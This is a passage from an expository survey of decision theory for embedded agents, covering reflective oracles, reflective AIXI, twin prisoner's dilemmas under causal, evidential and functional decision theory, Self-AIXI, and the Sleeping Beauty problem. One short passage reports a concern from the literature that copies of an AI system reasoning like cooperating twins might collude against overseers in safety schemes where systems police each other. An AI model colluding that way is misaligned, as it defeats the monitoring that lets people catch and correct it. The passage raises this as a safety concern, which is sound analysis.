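This proves that an oracle exists but does not produce one. Leike and colleagues give a program that approaches one by trial and error. It lists all possible queries and works in stages. At stage k, it gives each of the first k queries an answer that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, runs the machines in those queries for k steps, and rejects any set of answers that already breaks the definition. It then tries to extend a surviving set to stage k + 1, and goes back if it can't. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the program returns to each stage only finitely many times,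 and every answer converges.

At least one reflective oracle is therefore *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge on its answers, although nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Not every reflective oracle has this property.

A limit-computable reflective oracle is therefore also weaker than a halting oracle. If a machine could use its queries to decide which programs stop, it could also work out when the estimates had come close enough. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself without making that query and do the opposite with certainty, so no reflective oracle could give an acceptable answer about it.

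### Reflective AIXI

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to give the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a large class of policies. They start from AIXI and replace the programs it considers with machines that can toss coins and query a reflective oracle. Some of these machines may never stop, so the probabilities of their outputs can sum to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, which gives every machine a complete set of probabilities. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

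Reflective AIXI is the agent that plans optimally with a weighted mixture of these worlds. The mixture belongs to the same class of worlds, and a machine with the oracle can carry out the optimal plan. To choose between two acts, the agent queries the oracle to compare their values, as Mia did, and lets the oracle break ties. A world that contains several of these agents is therefore among the worlds each of them considers.

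This makes realizability possible for an agent in a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself, but it doesn't solve AIXI's other problems with embeddedness. Reflective AIXI still takes its own actions as inputs and assumes that it will choose well later, so it would misjudge the faulty chip just as AIXI does.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on players who do not know the game. They supply a solution using a set that contains every strategy a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. The set includes all computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat, as well as best responses to beliefs that cover the whole set. They also extend the oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number.

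### Convergence in a known game

Suppose players repeat a game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, which a program can compute, and sees every move. Each gives some probability to every strategy in the set and plays a best response from that set. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, with probability 1 the play from some point on closely resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or that the others are Bayesian, a condition that Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

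If Mia and Dan care almost entirely about the current round of matching pennies, they will end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising, since a Bayesian always has a best response that involves no randomness. But that response may not be in the set, because finding it could require recognising exact ties, which the oracle does not reveal.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this result because the set is not neutral. It contains a random strategy without a deterministic counterpart. This strategy uses a numbered list of all the machines. In round t, it queries the oracle about what machine t would play and then does the opposite. If a deterministic strategy in the set is number 50, then in round 50 it makes a move that the random strategy would never make. The same is true of every other deterministic strategy in the set, in the round that matches its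 number.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because the payoffs here must be computable. There are only as many computable numbers as whole numbers, so a number drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable. Both theorems can therefore be true. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can fill in the probabilities of machines that never stop so that heads and tails have exactly equal values. This legitimately answers the impossibility proof, but it means that the oracle produces the exact ties that looked like an implausible coincidence in Foster and Young's game.

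### Why unknown games need Thompson sampling

The grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues imagine two players of matching pennies who know nothing about the rules or each other. Mia repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Dan always plays heads. Mia wins two rounds in three, although Dan could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads.

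Two players can both be good Bayesians and still never approach an equilibrium, even if both their priors give the true world positive probability. Suppose each starts out nearly certain that departing from their routine would lead to zero reward forever, as in Hutter's "hell". As long as the routine yields some reward, departing from it does not seem worth the risk. Each learns to predict the routine's rewards correctly, but because neither ever departs from it, they never see evidence against their initial belief.

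*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as though it were true, instead of averaging over all hypotheses. The player continues long enough to cover nearly all the future reward that matters at that point, then picks again. If Dan gives probability 0.99 to hell and 0.01 to matching pennies, he will pick matching pennies about one time in a hundred. The first time he plays tails and wins, he can rule out hell.

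If all players use Thompson sampling over the worlds that a machine with the oracle can compute, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues' proof requires a prior whose probabilities sum to exactly 1 and can be calculated to any precision, which rules out many Solomonoff-style priors.

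The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares a player only with the best that is still possible after what has already happened. If hell is real and Dan's experiment sends him there, every strategy earns zero from then on, so he counts as playing optimally. The players also needn't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so they may respond badly if someone does make one.

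### One oracle for everyone

All these results describe players with unlimited time to calculate. Limit-computability brings the results slightly closer to real machines, because a program could approximate both a suitable oracle and the strategies that use it. But the proof gives no rate of convergence, so nobody knows how much computing a player would need to get within, say, 1 per cent of the right answers.

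The assumption that all players use the same oracle is harder to defend. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about ties and about machines that never stop. If one driver's oracle predicts that everyone will keep left and the other's predicts that everyone will keep right, each driver is rational by their own oracle, but they crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see what could justify the assumption in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It makes more sense for one agent that predicts itself, because that agent can use the same oracle for its own behaviour and for the rest of the world.

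## Identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma

Players who use a reflective oracle can predict each other, but each still treats its own move as an input that gives no information about the others. This is hard to justify when the other player is running the same program. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two copies of one program play a single round and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other has the same code, but cares only about its own payoff.

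| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields more in both columns. But if the program is deterministic and both copies receive the same input, they make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent gets $1,000,000 if its twin cooperates, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin's choice corresponds to the contents of the closed box, and the extra $1,000 to the money in the open one.

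### One program, two acts

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw one for this dilemma, with the shared code as the common cause of both acts. In outline:

```
          shared source code
            /            \
           v              v
   agent's policy    twin's policy
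           |              |
           v              v
     agent's act      twin's act
            \            /
             v          v
           agent's payoff
```

The code compiles into a rule called the policy. The agent's act and its twin's are correlated because both depend on the same code, but neither act causes the other.

Causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the causal graph. It cuts the arrow from the agent's policy to its act and sets the act directly. After the cut, the act carries no information about the code, so the twin cooperates with the same probability q whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q for every value of q.

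Evidential decision theory conditions on the act without cutting any causal links. The act is evidence about the agent's policy, and so about the code and the twin. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, while at p = 0.7 they are worth 2.1 and 2.2.

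This reasoning requires the agent to be somewhat uncertain about itself. If it already knew its own policy, it would learn nothing more about the code from its act, so it would have no evidential reason to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent can find out what its policy does only by deciding.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, intervenes on the policy instead of the act. The agent considers what would happen if its code compiled differently wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with an extra arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. The two policies then change together, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If the intervention altered only the compiled program in one room, the twin's program would stay the same and defecting would still be better.

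### Calculators and predictors

An agent that follows functional decision theory regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculate 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. They call this shared dependence on the same function *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green one.

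Twins may be similar without being identical. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated. An agent that sets its output to "cooperate" expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, as in the evidential calculation, so it cooperates. It defects against an opponent that does not share its decision function. In practice, it may be hard to tell how much of an observed agreement comes from shared reasoning and how much, like the colour of the calculators, does not.

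Like updateless decision theory, functional decision theory chooses a policy without conditioning on what the agent has observed. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the money there. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 wins $990,010 on average, and one that would take both boxes wins about $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues compare several theories on all three problems.

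| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Ignoring observations is therefore enough to win the million from the transparent boxes, but it does not make a causal agent cooperate with its twin.

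Functional decision theory requires agents to consider what would happen if their decision function had a different output. If the function outputs "defect", it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it output "cooperate" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such questions the theory's main drawback. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory.

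MacDermott and colleagues raise a related problem about evidence. A causal agent can learn the effects of its acts from randomized experiments, and an evidential agent can learn from records of what similar agents did and received. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent could learn what it needs to know. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

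### Managing the news

The case for defecting starts from the fact that the agent cannot affect what its twin does. Someone who knew the twin's choice and wanted the agent to do well would advise it to defect, whatever that choice was. On this view, an agent that cooperates is managing the news, because it chooses the act that would be nicest to hear about even though defecting would leave it better off.

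The smoking lesion problem illustrates the charge. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The risk of cancer is 99 per cent with the lesion and 1 per cent without it, and smoking does not change either figure. An agent using the evidential formula gives up smoking if smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point. She loses the $1,000 without changing whether she has the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion does not depend on the output of her decision function.

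Evidential decision theorists reply with the *tickle defence*. The agent already feels an urge to smoke, and once she has taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that this defence can also lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would similarly undermine cooperation between twins if they could detect their own inclinations before acting.

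Critics of causal reasoning say it ignores something the agent knows about itself. The agent is certain that both copies will act alike, but its calculation still includes the payoff of 5 it would get by defecting alone. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, uses identical agents to question causal graphs that treat an agent's action as a single, atomic node. Such a graph may be convenient in practice, but it may not identify the best action.

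Cooperating twins get 3 each, while defecting twins get 1 each. A causal decision theorist can reply that a defecting agent did as well as possible against the twin it faced, and was just unlucky to face a twin that defected. The payoffs cannot settle this disagreement, because those who favor cooperation are comparing kinds of agent, while the causal decision theorist is comparing the acts available to one agent.

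As in the High/Low card game, causal reasoning is not reflectively consistent here. Before its program is copied, a causal agent would choose to rewrite it to cooperate with copies of itself, because the change would affect the programs in both rooms. It would refuse to make the same change after the copying, because only one program would be affected.

Programs may often meet exact copies of themselves, which people rarely do. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous, because some AI safety proposals have several systems police each other and rely on them not to cooperate. Systems that reason like cooperating twins might collude against their overseers.

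### An agent that predicts itself

The calculations so far take p as given, but a learning agent has to estimate it from experience, including experience of its own behaviour. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. It has a weighted list of possible environments and a separate weighted list of policies it might be following. For each available action, it calculates the reward it expects from taking that action and then behaving as its list of policies predicts. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

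Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI could expect to choose badly after a technician installs a faulty chip, as long as a policy on its list describes that behavior. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that people plan similarly, because we plan without knowing which strategy we will follow.

Self-AIXI optimises only its next choice, but its improvements can build on each other. Once it learns that it usually improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, it includes that improvement in its predictions, and its next choice can improve on them again. Catt and colleagues concluded that under certain assumptions it eventually plans as well as AIXI. One assumption is that it gives enough weight, among the policies on its list, to the policy it actually follows, which reflective oracles can guarantee. Another is, roughly, that unusual actions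 do not lead to situations where its predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, shows that the assumption about unusual actions can fail. For some versions of Solomonoff's prior, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, and proves without these assumptions that it then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

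Self-AIXI learns about environments only from its percepts and about its policy only from its actions, so its own choice gives it no evidence about what its twin is doing. Although it has a self-model, it still reasons as a separated agent.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two lists with one. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. An action is then evidence about the world, as with joint AIXI. The agent chooses what they call an *embedded best response*, the policy with the highest expected reward given this evidence. Unlike joint AIXI, the agent can use an oracle that lets its hypotheses include universes containing agents like itself.

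Any such universe divides into the agent's policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. If w is the agent's prior probability, the *degree of functional similarity* between the two parts is

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

S is positive if the policy and the environment are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. For example, suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and that they are the same type with probability 0.9. Each matching pair has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the two were independent, so S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. For each mismatched pair, S is log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.3 bits.

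If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a separated agent. The name is slightly misleading, because S measures any connection in the agent's prior and would also be positive for an opponent that the agent expected to be its opposite.

In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Defecting gains 1 against an independent player, whatever that player does, but cooperating gains 1 against a copy, because the copy will cooperate too. The agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks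 the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 0.2. Both agents defect at first, but every matching move is evidence that they are copies, since an independent player might have moved differently. The second column of the table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an independent player would always have defected | Probability of a copy | Next move |
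| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.29 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, they always cooperate. But if the chance in the second column never fell below 0.25, the probability of a copy would never rise above one half, and they would defect forever. So two identical agents can end up either always cooperating or always defecting, depending on their prior.

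### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and each agent correctly predicts the course of play. Its beliefs can still be wrong about acts that nobody takes. Such acts have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are 0/0, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Meulemans and colleagues define these missing values as limits. With the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both twins cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because it believes its twin will defect if it does. In the limit, the agent is certain that both will cooperate and still expects only 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium, although not a Nash equilibrium.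 But if the agent had instead given probability ε to defecting while its twin cooperates, it would expect 5 from defecting in the limit, and it can't learn which limit is right from anything that happens during mutual cooperation.

An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom. The agents know each other's actual policies, and they share one probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, which they use to judge what would follow from actions that no agent takes. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if the agents are independent under this distribution, and mutual cooperation is also one if they are copies under it.

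The main convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which players see every move and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent:

- gives a grain of truth to the universe it is actually in, which includes its own policy;
- gives some probability to every possible finite history, so that no act is ever 0/0;
- plays an embedded best response.

Then, for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are playing an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, meaning they respond perfectly to beliefs within ε of the truth. If they all started with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

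The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, and it could be permanent defection. When agents also have to learn the rewards of their actions, a similar theorem holds but is much less informative. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Like the matching-pennies players who feared "hell", an agent may never test its beliefs about what would happen if it departed from its routine.

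### Does simplicity favour copies?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior that favours short programs should make an agent expect others like itself. Describing a universe with two identical agents requires only one agent program. If each program takes 100 bits and an instruction to use one twice takes 10, two copies take 110 bits and two different programs take 200. The prior therefore gives any particular pair of copies 2⁹⁰ times the weight of any particular pair of different programs.

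They suggest that this supports a high α, but the example shows that it need not. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many pairs of different programs as pairs of copies, so the pairs of copies together have only about a thousandth of the weight. Seeing matching moves would raise this figure, but a simplicity prior also gives considerable weight to the short program that always defects. If that program takes 5 bits, an independent player has at least a 1/32 chance of defecting in every round. Two agents that began by defecting would then never think they were probably copies.

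Meulemans and colleagues prove a more limited result. Solomonoff's prior always connects policies with environments, whichever universal computer defines it, and some pairs have arbitrarily high functional similarity. An agent with this prior will therefore treat its actions as evidence about the rest of the universe, though this may not be enough to make it cooperate.

They also argue that an embedded agent should reason evidentially. In their view, causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe. Nothing intervenes from outside, so cutting the causal arrow to the agent's act discards evidence. They add that an agent uncertain about its own policy can get the benefits of functional decision theory without supposing anything logically impossible. Their approach resembles current foundation models, large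 neural networks trained to predict both actions and percepts.

A causal decision theorist can agree that deliberation is a physical process and still ask what the resulting act will cause. The smoker with the lesion is part of her world too, yet giving up smoking does not protect her. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, so the resulting cooperation does not independently support their choice.

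Observing the agents would not settle the question either. Meulemans and colleagues show that a separated agent can learn to cooperate with its twin by coming to believe, falsely, that its move causes the twin to copy it. Nothing will contradict this belief as long as the twins keep making the same moves.

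## Sleeping Beauty: not knowing which day it is

Memory loss can put one person in a position similar to that of the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, because she may face the same choice twice without knowing whether she has faced it before. In the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her *credence* (degree of belief) be that the coin landed heads?

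Arnold Zuboff devised cases of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included one in a 1997 article on forgetful decision-makers and gave reasons for two answers without choosing between them. Robert Stalnaker named the problem. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that the answer is 1/3, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it is 1/2. Philosophers have since called the two sides thirders and halfers.

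### Elga's 1/3 and Lewis's 1/2

When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). Elga's argument has four steps.

1. Suppose someone told her that the coin landed tails. She could not tell T1 from T2, and exactly the same facts about the world as a whole hold in both. She should find them equally likely, so P(T1) = P(T2).
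2. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday evening to toss it. That should make no difference to her credence on waking.
3. Suppose they do wait, and someone tells her that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is now her credence that a fair coin will land heads when somebody tosses it later that day. This should be 1/2, so P(H1) = P(T1).
4. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and each has probability 1/3. The coin landed heads only in H1, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

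The result is odd because her credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she has since learned nothing about the world that she did not expect to learn. Elga accepts that her credence changes anyway. The day of the week had no bearing on her credence in heads on Sunday, but it does once she wakes, because heads has probability 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. She gives Monday a credence of 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

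Lewis thought that only new evidence about the coin could justify a change. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no such evidence, and her credence should stay at 1/2. He agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 are equally likely, which gives each of them 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, Bayes' law raises her credence in heads to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

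If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, she will therefore think, before the toss, that a fair coin is twice as likely to land heads as tails. Lewis accepted this, but many philosophers find it implausible. "Double halfers" hold that her credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. This requires them to give up the ordinary use of Bayes' law for learning what day it is.

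### Two assumptions about observers

The two answers follow from two general rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world, which Armstrong (2011) states in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you give each possible world its ordinary probability, then reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in that world. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, given what you know. In Beauty's case, each waking counts as an observer.

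| Assumption | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both have unwelcome consequences, which are easiest to see in Nick Bostrom's extreme version, where tails leads to a million wakings. Under self-indication, Beauty wakes with a credence in heads of about one in a million, even though the coin is fair. Under self-sampling, she wakes with a credence of 1/2, but if she then learns that it is the first day, she becomes almost certain of heads.

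Self-sampling also depends on a *reference class*, the group from which you imagine yourself picked. Suppose a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and 98 other people exist in either case. If the machine created you and the class contains only the people it creates, your credence in heads should be 1/2. If the class contains everyone, the probability that the machine created you is 1/99 on heads and 2/100 on tails, so learning that it did lowers your credence in heads to about 0.34. Self-indication gives 1/3 with either class.

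### Is waking up evidence?

Elga also mentions a simpler argument for 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Tarłowski (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, objects that we can't infer anything about a single run from this long-run share. The first waking in the series follows heads with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/8. These probabilities converge to 1/3 however the series begins. Tarłowski takes this to favour 1/2 for a single experiment. But 1/2 is the probability for a waking that Beauty knows to be the first, and Elga agrees that her credence should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. So the objection weakens the long-run argument but doesn't support the halfers.

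Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, challenges Lewis's premise that waking gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, whether or not the researchers are about to wake her. In the dream she knows that it is Monday or Tuesday, but not which. The dream doesn't depend on the coin, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. Part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, in which case the researchers would let her sleep. When they wake her, she can rule this out, so her credence in heads must fall. If she thought the four combinations of coin and day equally likely in the dream, it falls to 1/3.

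Halfers can reply that Beauty does not dream in the original problem. Ackermans answers that the dream gives her no evidence about the coin, so she has the same relevant evidence whether or not she dreams. Even without dreaming, she could work out what she would have believed after the dream. The reply therefore succeeds only if two people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences because they got it in a different order.

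Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, argues for 1/3 from the position of an outsider, a prince who may or may not meet Beauty. Suppose he visits on a randomly chosen day and finds her awake. The probability of finding her awake was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so his credence in heads drops to 1/3. If Beauty reasons as Lewis did, she stays at 1/2, because a visit today was equally likely in all three situations she could be in. The two can then still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

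Schwarz concedes that the evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, but he still defends 1/2. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025), he asks how Beauty should plan on Sunday to update her beliefs if she wants them to be accurate and knows that she may lose her memory. After tails, she will have the same credence on two mornings. Suppose her penalty for a credence of h in heads is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. Schwarz favours averaging the penalties for the two tails mornings, which makes her expected penalty lowest at h = 1/2. Adding them would make it lowest at h = 1/3.

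Ackermans found that the answer from Schwarz's version of averaging depends heavily on the details of the experiment. It gives 1/2 only if the drug is used on Monday after tails but not after heads. It gives 1/3 in Lewis's version, where Beauty forgets Monday in either case, and 3/7 in Elga's, where she forgets every waking. The answers differ because a Beauty without memories on Wednesday has to form her beliefs afresh, which adds another occasion to average over. Ackermans repairs the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three versions, but it still gives a different answer if she dreams. Schwarz's defence also changes the question from how strongly Beauty's evidence supports heads to which habit of belief would serve her best.

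### A defence of 1/2 from 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 without Schwarz's concession. He compares the long-run argument to a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. A third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. He also discusses Berry Groisman's example, in which someone puts one green ball in a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The probability of putting in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, and the probability of later drawing one out is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's situation is like drawing a ball, and Zhang thinks it is like putting one in. The example clarifies the disagreement but can't resolve it, because the two sides disagree about whether Beauty should treat her present waking as a draw from all the wakings.

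Zhang argues against Elga that moving the toss to Monday evening gives Beauty extra information. When she learns that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. In the original version the toss has already happened, and Zhang puts this credence at 2/3. But if her credence on learning that it is Monday is 1/2 when the toss comes later, and T1 and T2 are equally likely, then by Elga's arithmetic her credence on waking should be 1/3 in that version. Her credence on waking would then depend, awkwardly, on whether the researchers toss the coin on Sunday or Monday, although this affects neither when she wakes nor what she experiences. Lewis avoided this by giving 2/3 in both versions once she learns that it is Monday.

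Zhang also answers an argument by Michael Titelbaum. A friend rolls a die on Sunday. If the number is odd, he will show Beauty red paper if she wakes on Monday and blue paper if she wakes on Tuesday. If it is even, he will swap the colours. The four combinations of heads or tails with odd or even are equally likely. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with an even number, so the probability of heads is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she sees blue. Titelbaum concludes that it was already 1/3 before she looked. Zhang accepts both figures but points out that after tails Beauty sees both colours, so "she sees red" and "she sees blue" are not mutually exclusive, and her credence before looking can still be 1/2.

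Zhang's arithmetic is right, but it means that Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads and knows that it will drop to 1/3 as soon as she looks at the paper, whatever its colour. Darren Bradley's answer is better for a halfer. He says that seeing red on this particular waking has a probability of 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so Beauty's credence stays at 1/2.

### What a ticket on tails is worth

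Many philosophers have tried to settle the matter with bets. Suppose that at each waking somebody offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, always at the same price x. If her policy is to buy, she ends up with one losing ticket after heads and two winning tickets after tails. On average she gains

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is zero when x = 2/3. Seen from Sunday, she should buy at any price below about 67 cents. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because on Sunday they all give heads 1/2.

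The amount she will pay for a ticket at a waking depends on both her credence and her decision theory. A causal reasoner treats what she does at any other waking as fixed, so she values one ticket at her credence in tails. An evidential reasoner expects to do the same thing at both wakings after tails, because she cannot tell them apart, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails.

| | Credence 1/3 in heads | Credence 1/2 in heads |
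| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Pays up to 2/3 | Pays up to 1/2 |
| Evidential | Pays up to 4/5 | Pays up to 2/3 |

The causal thirder pays up to 2/3 because that is her credence in tails. For the evidential halfer, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), the same formula as on Sunday, so she also pays up to 2/3. Both therefore follow the best policy, and you could not tell from their bets which of them gives heads 1/3 and which gives it 1/2.

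The evidential thirder calculates her expected gain as ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), which is positive when x is below 4/5. In effect, she counts the second tails ticket twice, once by giving tails a higher credence and once by assuming that she will buy both. At 75 cents she buys every time and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

The causal halfer errs in the opposite direction. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a bet that wins her $60 after heads and loses her $40 at each waking after tails. Taken by itself, each bet seems worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = $10. But after tails she loses $80 in all, so always accepting costs her $10 on average.

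Someone can exploit either mistake with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the victim finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that it works only against halfers who are also causal reasoners, and built a second against evidential thirders. Zhang gives the stakes for these bets. The bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to them so that the victim prefers accepting to refusing.

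| Victim | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each waking | Total after heads | Total after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal halfer | −15 on heads, +15 on tails | +10 on heads, −10 on tails | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential thirder | +15 on heads, −15 on tails | −20 on heads, +5 on tails | −5 | −5 |

Zhang uses these results to support 1/2, arguing that causal decision theory does not suit the problem. Its usual examples hold past events fixed, whereas on Monday, Beauty has yet to make her Tuesday choice. He adds that a causal halfer who foresaw the trap could refuse to take part in the experiment. Neither point favours 1/2 over 1/3. Refusing avoids the loss but does not make her attitudes to the bets consistent. If evidential reasoning is correct for Beauty, that shows only that betting does not count against 1/2, and thirders can equally say that causal reasoning is correct and that betting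 does not count against 1/3.

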